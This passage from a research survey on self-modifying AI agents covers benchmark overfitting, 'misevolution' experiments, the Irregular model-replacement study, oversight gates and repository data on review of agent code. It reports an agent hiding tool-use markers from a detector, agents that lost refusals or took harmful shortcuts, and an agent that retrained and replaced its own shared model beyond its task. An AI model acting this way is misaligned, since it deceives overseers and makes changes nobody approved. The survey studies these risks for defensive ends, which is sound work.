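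Ben Sghaier and colleagues then examined which kinds of code change correlated with performance. Releases in which new features made up more of the changed code solved more problems (a correlation of 0.44) but also used more tokens (0.40). Releases with more reorganising of existing code solved fewer problems (−0.37), and those with more bug fixes used more tokens without solving more problems. The new features may not have caused the better results, since they may have been more common when the tool was good for other reasons. When the researchers compared each release with the one before it, which removes slow trends, no kind of change was significantly related to the share of problems solved.

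The study also grouped the changes by the part of the scaffold they affected. The risky parts appeared to be the code that formats requests to the model and reads its replies, and the code that decides how much of the conversation the model sees. This is plausible, because those two parts determine everything the model reads. Changes to security code looked harmless. However, the statistics are weak. Nine measures, ten parts, three outcomes and two kinds of analysis allow up to 540 comparisons, of which about 27 would look significant by chance. The study reports 11 significant results. It describes its significance levels as corrected for this problem, but those for the correlations match uncorrected values.

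Individual cases are more convincing. Version 0.1.5 rewrote the tools for searching code and changed how their output appears to the model. It solved 26% of the problems, the same as the previous version, but used 52% more tokens. Every change had passed the project's automatic tests, which check that the software works, not how well the agent performs. A self-extending system that relies on ordinary tests to accept changes to its scaffold would miss the same kind of regression.

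### Gaming and overfitting the score

An agent may raise its benchmark score without getting better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false claims about tool use. Their agents sometimes wrote that they had used a tool, and invented its output, when no tool had run. To detect this, the researchers looked for certain markers of tool use in the agent's log. One agent raised its score by no longer writing the markers to the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. The researchers report that the system also found changes that did address the false claims, but they could not distinguish the two kinds of change by score alone.

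The agent could do this because the detector depended on records that the agent's own code produced. The coding benchmarks were safer in this respect because their tests were not part of the code the agent was editing. In a self-editing system, the validator and the logs it relies on should likewise be outside the code that the agent can change.

Overfitting needs no such trick, because picking the best of many scores favours lucky agents. Suppose 80 agents each have an independent 50% chance of solving any task, and the system tests all of them on 60 tasks. The scores have a standard deviation of

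√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points,

and the best of 80 will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. It will therefore appear to solve about 65% of the tasks, although it is no better than the others. Testing the leading agents on further tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does on SWE-bench, reduces this error. A second effect comes on top of luck, because the edits themselves respond to failures on the same few tasks and may help only with those.

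Ren, Rong and colleagues measured how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks. They reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, along with a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. Both selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The third system in the table, ELITE, is the researchers' own and does not use task results. It writes seven variants of an agent, each with one improvement, reads their code, and combines the improvements that fit together. The scores are averages of three runs.

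| System | SWE-bench Pro (used for selection) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that select by score gained more than 26 points on the tasks used for selection and almost nothing elsewhere. The failure to improve elsewhere is a stronger sign of overfitting than the large gain, since ELITE gained nearly as much on the same tasks without using their results. The results were less clear with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 15 points on the selection tasks, 6 on Verified and 8 on Polyglot, but each of the two older systems had only one run with this model.

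A closer comparison is with a variant of ELITE that also wrote seven versions but, instead of combining them, kept the one that solved the most of 30 Pro tasks. This raised the result on Pro to 91.7% and lowered the other two results to 70.0% and 62.0%. It was a single run, and the developers of the best-performing method made the whole comparison, so it needs repeating.

These results seem to contradict the original experiment, in which an agent that had evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that the first gains came from fixing obvious weaknesses, such as having to overwrite whole files, that slow down a weak model on any task. A newer model may cope with those weaknesses, so more of the remaining gains would be specific to the benchmark.

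ELITE still relies on checks, accepting a new version only if the code loads, the tools respond and the main program runs. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed these checks, the average score on the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Even with the checks, two of the five versions accepted in one run were worse than their predecessors, which the researchers found only by testing them afterwards.

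Other groups have begun to guard against overfitting in different ways. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base some edits on an agent's attempts at several tasks, or on how an agent from another line handled the same task, instead of on one failure. They prove that this speeds up improvement in a simplified model where the effects of changes add up. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) steer the search with one set of tasks and report results on another. In one of their comparisons, the agent chosen by the Huxley-Gödel method solved 85.1% of the second set, compared with 81.2% for the starting scaffold. This gain of about four points is much smaller than the 30 points that the Darwin Gödel Machine reported on SWE-bench, but the newer agent also started much higher.

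A system that extends itself for one user could set aside some of that user's past requests, with results the user has confirmed, and use them only to decide whether to keep a new scaffold. This test set would be small and would become slightly less reliable each time it was reused. It would also measure only whether the agent does its work, so it could miss a change that weakened the agent's safety behaviour.

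## Experiments on harm from self-modification

Researchers have begun to test whether agents that modify themselves still refuse harmful requests and protect private data.

Self-modification can cause harm in three ways. The agent can make a mistake that persists because the system saves and reuses it, like the Beijing clock in a forecast function. The agent can also change more than the user requested, for instance by altering a setting that every function shares when asked to correct a forecast. Finally, outside material, such as a software package or a web page, can contaminate what the agent saves. All three can happen to agents that keep nothing between tasks, but then most of the harm ends with the task.

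### What changes when a system keeps its changes

Reusing code does not by itself cause more errors. Suppose one script in ten has a fault that gives a wrong result in 5% of uses. Over 200 requests, a system that writes a new script every time produces

200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1

wrong result on average. A system that saves its first script and reuses it has the same average, but a 90% chance of no errors at all and a 10% chance of about ten. Anyone who finds the fault can correct all later uses at once.

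Saved code becomes more dangerous as the system keeps and reuses it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that a dangerous tool stays in the library if it proves useful. The agent may also apply it to tasks that its testers didn't anticipate.

A change that exceeds the request becomes the starting point for later tasks, including those of users who never asked for it. Restarting an ordinary agent usually clears contamination, but a self-evolving agent may already have written it into its memory, tools or model parameters, where it survives a restart. Lin and colleagues add that tools an agent makes for itself have no outside record of their origin, and that nobody can precisely undo a change to a model's parameters. Restoring a saved copy of the old model discards everything the model has learned since.

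### Safety lost during ordinary improvement

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-evolution that takes an unintended course and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

To study changes to the model itself, the researchers tested systems that had trained on tasks of their own making. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. All the models that trained on self-made tasks responded less safely to harmful requests afterwards, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps, the share of safe responses drifted downwards. Another agent, which operates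 a computer, trained on tasks built around its own failures. After training, it stopped avoiding phishing websites and carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused.

Memory can have a similar effect while the model stays the same. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. When it had these notes, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which it successfully produced such code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

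Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then a new request for which that shortcut was wrong. Across seven models, the agents took the harmful shortcut in an average of 71.8% of cases with the history and in none without it. One medical agent, whose history showed good feedback for reassuring users, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

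Such a change can happen suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, the agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Each check of its behaviour used only ten test requests, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

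The workflow experiment used AFlow, a system that rearranges an agent's steps to improve its scores. After 20 rounds of optimisation on short Python problems, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow looked innocuous because it only made three separate attempts and then selected from them. But the selection step favoured more detailed answers, which can do more damage when the request is harmful. The weather prototype chooses among its versions by agreement, so it may not have this weakness.

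### Tools that agents write and use again

The experiment on tools is the closest to self-extending software. Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of similar tasks, each aimed at a different kind of security weakness. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second called for more caution, such as when someone might have tampered with the archive. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

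Agents running on eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The lowest rate was 56%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest was 76%, for GPT-4o. A single case changes a model's rate by four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini's result is less trustworthy because the same model was the judge.

On average, the saved tool was insecure in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check. A validator that caught every insecure tool at installation would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe cases.

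In another case, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The tool worked as the agent had intended when writing it, and would still have passed its original tests.

The main results do not include a comparison with agents that write new code for the second task, so it is unclear how much of the 65.5% is due to reuse. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably write safer tools. The distinction between unsafe tools and unsafe use may apply to newer models too, because a better-written tool can still be used in the wrong setting.

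Agents were even worse at rejecting unsafe external tools, refusing at most 7.3% of projects that contained hidden malicious code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that contamination in a self-modifying agent often survives later rounds of improvement on clean material.

### Inherited failures and successful self-edits

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) examined unintentional mistakes over several changes, using 100 series of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from code an agent had left. The agents' code made later tasks harder, but only because it left tests failing, not because of how it was written. Similarly, in SlopCodeBench, tangled code barely predicted whether the next change would fail.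 These results suggest that a self-extending system should fix failing tests before adding anything else.

Self-modification does not always cause harm, even when an agent changes its own model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters improved itself by editing some of them, and submitted only edits that had worked in its own tests. Smaller models made no edit or damaged themselves. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own parameters between periods of work and confirms the edits on reserved tasks. It did not collapse after repeated edits. However, the only outside signal was whether it completed its tasks, so its success is little evidence about refusals or privacy. Shao and colleagues found that both deteriorated while agents got better at their work.

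*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen (2026), lists independent validation and interactions between updates among the main constraints on self-improving systems. Both are harder to handle when an agent changes a part that several programs share.

### A repair that replaced the model

An agent made such a change in experiments by Irregular, an AI security company. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which Irregular published in September 2026, concerns models whose parameters an organisation can download, run and change on its own computers. In the experiments, one copy of a model powered an application, and another copy, loaded from the same saved parameters, powered the coding agent that maintained the application.

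The application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. At first, it got none of the test queries right. The coding agent was told that users were receiving incorrect outputs and that it should make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, the model's parameters, and a way to deploy a new model. Its instructions did not mention training or replacing anything.

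The agent identified the shared model as the cause, retrained it, and replaced the original with the retrained version. The application and every later instance of the coding agent then ran on that version.

More capable models were more likely to attempt this. Access to the parameters and training tools also made agents more likely to propose retraining, while a clear way to fix the application itself made them less likely to do so. Capable models proposed retraining even when neither the task nor the project files hinted at it, but they completed the whole replacement less reliably than they proposed it. The experiments show that a routine request can lead an agent to replace its own model, but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary maintenance.

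Irregular also examined other effects of retraining. An updated model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, an agent retrained the model, which removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service and agent that used the shared model, and testing only kelp queries would not have detected either one.

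Whether the agent exceeded its instructions is debatable, since they specified an outcome and retraining is a normal way to improve a model. Irregular argues that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but that nobody has separately approved the lasting change they produce together. This is convincing because the change affects other users, and permission to repair one application does not normally include permission to change every service that shares its model.

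### How far the experiments invited the harm

Researchers studying a harm tend to build situations that make it easy to cause. Irregular gave the agent access to everything needed to replace the model and chose a language the model could not have known. Shao and colleagues wrote the misleading histories themselves and designed each pair of tool tasks to target a known weakness. One of the three systems Roesner and Kohno studied became contaminated only after they changed its instructions, but the other two did so without any such change. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often agents cause harm in everyday use.

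Comparisons between conditions within one setup are more robust. The misleading histories were artificial, but the same models behaved safely without them, so the histories caused the harm. Irregular varied the conditions and found that retraining was less likely when there was a clear alternative. That finding is useful to an operator even if the overall setup made retraining tempting.

The objection hardly applies to self-training and workflow optimisation. In those experiments, the systems improved themselves on ordinary coding, planning or computer-use tasks, and the researchers used harmful requests only to compare behaviour before and after. A developer could cause the same loss of safety without doing anything unusual, and would not notice it if they checked only the scores on useful tasks.

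### Which protections researchers have tested

Shao and colleagues tested short instructions as remedies. They told the agent with memory to treat past cases as references and make its own decision, and they added an instruction to the workflow's selection step to pay attention to safety. The table shows the responses to requests for harmful code.

| Part of the agent | Response | Before self-modification | After | After, with the instruction |
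|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions reversed only about 20% to 38% of the decline in safety. Further safety training was no more effective, raising one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%. Telling agents to assess an outside project before accepting it helped much more, raising refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0% with one model and from 2.7% to 68.5% with another. The agents still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects, and because the test included no safe projects, it did not measure how many of those they would also refuse.

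An instruction is a weak protection because the agent can ignore it. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a gate outside the agent. After a failure, the agent can propose a new rule for its own behaviour, which applies provisionally while the gate evaluates it. The gate makes the rule permanent only if

(gain on the failure that prompted the rule) > 0 and (loss on protected cases) ≤ m,

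where m is a fixed margin. For example, an agent that notices late London forecasts might propose to subtract one day from every date. This would correct London in the evening but break Beijing, so a gate with a Beijing forecast among its protected cases would reject it. In the experiments, rules that fixed one problem caused regressions elsewhere often enough to affect the gate's decisions.

The gate prevents regressions only in behavior that its protected cases test. Shao and colleagues' coding agent could have passed a gate that tested only programming, even though its refusal rate fell by 45 points. The protected cases therefore need to include harmful requests and private data as well as old functions.

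The gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that the agent must also be unable to edit the gate or the records the gate relies on. Lin and colleagues make the more general point that a safety check inside the scaffold becomes one more component for the system to optimise. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in a security vendor's list of risks, recommends write-protecting an agent's code and settings, checking them for alterations, and requiring approval for changes, but it reports no tests of these measures. Irregular's comparison is indirect evidence for limiting permissions, since agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the parameters and training tools.

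Irregular recommends deciding whether a task allows changes to the model, and separately controlling how a new model is evaluated and approved. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for large, deployed recommendation systems. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 tried more than 2,000 configurations of edits to a model's parameters in a sandbox with controlled access. It measured large effects again on data from other days and discarded those that changed direction. Engineers chose which versions to test with users and which to release, and the agent could deploy a model only after an engineer approved it. The engineers based their approval on test results, so they did not need to interpret individual parameters.

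For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose an automatic scan before installation and a second check by a language model whenever the agent uses the tool in a new setting. They did not test this proposal, but their results support using both checks, because a scan might catch insecure tools but not unsafe uses of secure ones. SelfEvolve and the weather prototype lack the second check.

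Records of where code came from also have little experimental support, but they would make cleanup easier. For each function, a system could store the request that prompted it, the model that wrote it, any outside material the agent read, and the functions that depend on it. If a package turned out to be malicious, an operator could find everything the agent had built with it.

Rolling back to an earlier version depends on such records. Roesner and Kohno's finding suggests that an operator should restore a version from before the contamination instead of hoping further improvement will remove it. Tayebati and colleagues keep the model fixed and store changes as readable rules, partly so that people can reverse them. But restoring old code does not undo what the new code has already done. If a faulty function in the expense tracker has written the wrong amounts to expenses.csv, the operator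 also needs a backup of the data.

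## What code repositories show after agents' changes are merged

Public code repositories show what happened when agents changed software that people were already using, whereas in experiments researchers choose the tasks. Most studies of these repositories count pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. The author makes the change in a separate copy and asks the maintainers to accept it. Automatic tests usually run on that copy, and reviewers may comment or ask for corrections. A maintainer then merges the change into the main version or closes the request. Many projects allow a maintainer to merge a change that nobody has read.

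### How researchers recognise an agent's work

GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, has no reliable record of whether a person or a model wrote each line, so researchers look for traces that agents leave. OpenAI's Codex works on branches whose names begin with "codex/", the agent Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds a line that names Claude as co-author. The public dataset AIDev uses such traces to attribute 932,791 pull requests up to August 2025 to five agents. Most of the studies below use parts of AIDev, so their results overlap and mainly concern the agents of early and mid-2025.

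In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked how often the rules are wrong by inspecting the history of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made every substantive change in 67% of them, the agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had made every substantive change in 6%. The rest were unclear. The opposite error is harder to measure, because a developer who uses an agent without leaving its usual marks counts as a human author.

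Both errors make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 6% of agents' changes and 3% of people's changes contain a fault. If a tenth of each group belongs in the other, researchers will measure 5.7% and 3.3%, and the agents' rate will appear to be 1.7 times the people's rate instead of twice it.

### How often nobody reviews an agent's change

Merging agents' changes without review has become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, covers the pull requests of 2,860 public repositories to which both agents and people had contributed. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agents' changes merged all of those changes without review, compared with 13% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of all merged agents' changes that no person had reviewed fell from more than 50% to about 12%, close to the 14% for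 people's changes.

It is less clear whether these reviews were independent. The table shows who took part in them, averaged over projects and the whole period, so its first row is higher than the figures for February 2026.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
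| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who ran an agent counts as the author of its changes, someone other than the author reviewed about 25% of agents' changes and 48% of people's. If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agents' changes rises to about 66%, higher than for people's. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. For self-extending software, review by the person who ran the agent provides little assurance, since that person may be a user who cannot read code.

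Projects that skipped reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of those that reorganised existing code, and 25% of bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%. Maintainers may regard tests as low-risk because they do not run in the finished product. But the experiments on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas showed that model-written regression tests sometimes pass only when the code behaves wrongly, so a test merged without review can help a bug persist for months.

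Half of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's changes. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight.

AI developers' own repositories show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and uses a stricter measure, counting only formal reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of changes without signs of AI received such a review, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with those signs. The gap disappears when the rates are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among heavily automated contributors, called "fleet operators" in the study, the rate fell below 30%. Their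 rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the study's methods could detect any AI-written changes, so part of the difference comes from how these people already worked.

### What practitioners say about review

To understand the reasons for such numbers, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers built a theory from the labels by hand.

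Most of the writers start by saying that agents multiply the code each developer produces, but reviewers have no more time to read it. Some reviewers respond by looking less closely. One writer said that engineers with 200 AI-generated changes to review in a single work cycle are "skimming, not reading". Others described reviewers becoming so tired that they approve changes without reading them.

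The code itself can also make reviewing harder. Several writers warned that agents' code looks clean and conventional even when it is wrong, so reviewers become less careful. Others complained that nobody could tell them why the code was written as it was, so they had to work out its purpose before they could judge it. Recording the request behind each function could supply some of this information and would also help with cleanup.

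Practitioners disagree about how much of the agents' code people should review. Some want people to read only risky changes, such as those to login code, and leave the rest to automatic checks. Others fear that developers who stop reading code will lose the understanding they need to review later changes. These accounts suggest how review can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because early adopters and companies that sell review tools write many of them and language models may have written some.

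### Three measures of what happens after merging

Rahman et al. measured how long added lines stayed unchanged. Two other studies looked directly for faults in merged changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, from the same Python projects and periods. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) searched for later changes that repaired earlier ones.

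| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents' changes compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Changes later identified as the source of a bug | Slightly fewer in all four periods; Cramér's V from 0.015 to 0.068 |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Changes with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% against 2.34%; odds ratio 1.62 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Added lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 28.0% against 34.5%; hazard ratio 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93) |

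**Bugs traced to their source.** Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, so all four differences in the first row are negligible. Only the one in the last period was statistically significant. To find the source of a bug, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues selected commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the lines changed in those commits back to the commits that had introduced them. This method makes many mistakes. For example, if a commit were called "fix typo in forecast description", the method would count the commit that added the description as the source of a bug. In an earlier test of the same tool, only 39% of the commits it identified had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of the commits that had.

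Errors on this scale can hide a real difference. Suppose 12% of agents' changes and 8% of people's introduce a bug. A method with those error rates would flag about 18% of the agents' changes and 16% of the people's. With an average of fewer than 600 changes of each kind per period, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance.

The choice of tasks, unlike the errors, might explain why the agents' rate was slightly lower each time. In these projects, agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies (the outside packages a program uses) and tests, and a change to documentation is unlikely to break a program. The researchers matched the changes by project and period, but not by task.

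Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked how often 4,505 changes made by agents were later fixed. About 23% were followed within 30 days by a change that AIDev classifies as a fix and that edited at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers judged a sample of these later changes, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest, to see whether each one really repaired the agent's change. Only 4.5% of the agents' changes had a verified fix, so counting every later fix to the same files would have overstated the share about fivefold.

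The table's comparison with people covers a shorter period shared by both groups. Agents' changes needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 than people's. The odds ratio compares changes within the same repositories. The odds of a fix were 62% higher for agents' changes, though the interval also allows for a much smaller or larger difference.

The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset. The dataset contained 5,044 merged pull requests by people, probably a small fraction of those in the same repositories. (The 489 Python projects that Mazloomzadeh's group started from had more than 220,000 closed pull requests.) People wrote 89% of the fixes found for people's changes but 27% of those found for agents' changes, so omitting fixes written by people would lower the measured fix rate more for people's changes than for agents'.

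When an agent's change was later fixed, the same agent wrote the fix in 70% of cases. Agents other than Codex wrote every commit in about three quarters of the fixes they opened; Codex is excluded because its commits rarely carry its name. An agent can evidently repair its own work once someone has found the fault, but the study does not show who found it.

**Survival of lines.** The hazard is the rate at which lines that are still unchanged get changed or deleted. If h(t) is the hazard t days after merging, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means that

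h(t) for agents' lines = 0.83 × h(t) for people's lines

in the same repository. The ratio is an average over the whole period. In the first two weeks it was 1.01, so agents' code was not being thrown away soon after it was merged, as some developers had feared.

This result depends on how the code is weighted. Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request the same weight so that a few enormous ones would not dominate. When every line had equal weight instead, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human-written code.

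A line of code can remain unchanged because nobody has noticed that it is wrong, so long survival does not prove quality. If faults in agents' code surfaced later than faults in people's code, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to agents' code. They made up 35.6% of those changes, compared with 32.5% for people's code, a difference too small to show whether agents' faults surface later.

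### Why the three results differ

The survival analysis and the study of fixes are compatible. Code can need slightly more early repairs and still last as long as other code, because most edits to existing code are improvements or adaptations, and an extra 13 fixes per 1,000 changes would barely affect the total number of edits.

The conflict between the other two studies is harder to resolve because both concern faults and draw on AIDev. The study of fixes has the better measure. One author checked a sample of its verified fixes and found that 90% were correct, against 39% for the bug-tracing method. But the study counts only fixes made within 30 days, and it probably misses many fixes that people wrote. On balance, agents' changes in 2025 seem to have needed early repairs somewhat more often than people's. None of the three studies supports the idea that agents' merged code is far worse.

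It is also uncertain whether more review would have prevented the repairs. Across the repositories, agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But among changes to the same repository, those with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes probably attract more review and contain more faults, so these correlations cannot show what effect review has.

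### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on code review under pressure comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

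The company's reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
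| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. The same company now produces 310, and about 99 have none, which is nine times as many as before. Reviewers commented on about 65 pull requests instead of 39, but the rest of the additional ones went to automated reviewers or were approved without a comment.

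Even so, the share of changes that reverted (undid) earlier ones did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that neither measure would detect every defect or a gradual loss of maintainability.

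Less reassuringly, they also estimate that each developer's bug fixes grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. The researchers could not tell which without the company's bug reports.

The company also had favourable conditions, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories. People there still reviewed about two thirds of all changes, whereas some teams now forbid human review.

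### Automated reviewers

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests less often when only automated reviewers had commented on them than when only people had. They merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests in the first group and 68.4% of the 1,176 in the second. They closed 34.9% of the first group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the second.

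A low merge rate may mean that reviewers are stopping faulty changes, as they should. The researchers therefore looked at the comments on the 98 changes in the first group that maintainers had closed. They searched for words that indicate a serious problem, such as a crash, a security weakness or poor performance, and checked the matches by hand. In 60% of these changes, fewer than about a third of the comments concerned such a problem.

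This suggests that automated reviewers produce a lot of noise, but not that the noise caused maintainers to abandon the changes. The researchers did not analyse comments on merged changes, which may have been just as noisy, and a useful comment need not contain any of the chosen words. Maintainers may also have paid less attention to proposals that no person had reviewed. More direct evidence comes from an earlier analysis that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, in which developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated reviewers' comments.

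Developers seem to use AI mainly to support their own reading of code. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand a change or guide their review, while only 13% to 23% let it write review comments autonomously. The survey did not support the claim that AI review removes the problem of volume.

None of these studies measured how many real faults an automated reviewer catches, which developers would need to know before relying on one in a self-extending system. Like models that write tests after seeing the code, such a reviewer might treat what the program does as what it was meant to do. Giving the reviewer the user's original request would at least let it compare the code with what the user asked for.

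### From merged changes to unreviewed ones

Studies of merged code exclude the many bad changes that maintainers had already rejected. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) began with 9,799 agent pull requests that showed some sign of human evaluation. Maintainers had rejected 37% of them. The researchers read 353 of the rejected requests and found that the agent had clearly failed in 36%, for example because tests broke or a reviewer said that the change did not work. Another 31% were rejected for reasons unrelated to the code's quality, such as a duplicate proposal, and 33% had no visible reason.

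Applied to all the pull requests, these shares imply that maintainers rejected about 13% because the agent had clearly failed, or up to 25% if every unexplained rejection was also a failure. Both figures are well above the 4.5% of merged changes that needed a verified fix within 30 days. A system without reviewers would need its validator to stop these failures. The validator would catch some of them, because some of the rejected changes had failed automatic tests.

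Maintainers mostly chose which changes to merge rather than improving them. Among 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found that people had asked for revisions or added their own commits in only 15%, and found no sign of either in 79%. The low rate of later fixes is therefore some evidence about the agents' own code, but only the code that maintainers were willing to accept.

Agents may also have received easier work, since many of their changes were to documentation and tests. Task type does not explain the whole difference, because agents' lines still lasted longer than people's (hazard ratio 0.87) when Rahman and colleagues compared only changes of the same type in the same repository. But two bug fixes can differ greatly in difficulty, and developers may keep the harder ones for themselves.

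The revert rate has a different weakness, because someone must notice a fault before anyone can undo it. Roughly,

revert rate = (share of changes with a serious fault) × (share of those faults that people notice and undo).

A revert rate of 2% could mean that 4% of changes have a serious fault and people undo half of those, or that 8% do and people undo a quarter. A company could move from the first case to the second, with no change in its revert rate, if its reviewers read a smaller share of the code. The revert rate would also not reflect the gradual structural decay that the long-run benchmarks measured.

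Finally, developers requested most of these changes. They could name the right files and read the code when something looked wrong, and their projects often had tests accumulated over years. An end user who asks for a new function usually has none of these advantages, and SelfEvolve's replica succeeded much less often when requests were in ordinary words. But a personal expense tracker is far simpler than a popular open-source project, so an agent may make fewer mistakes in it. The repository studies don't show which effect is larger, because they include no comparable group of users who cannot read the code.

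## Reports from teams that skip code review, and reported incidents

In the projects that the repository studies cover, people could read an agent's changes, even if nobody did. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sets stricter rules for a team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to firms' computer systems. People may not write or review the team's code.

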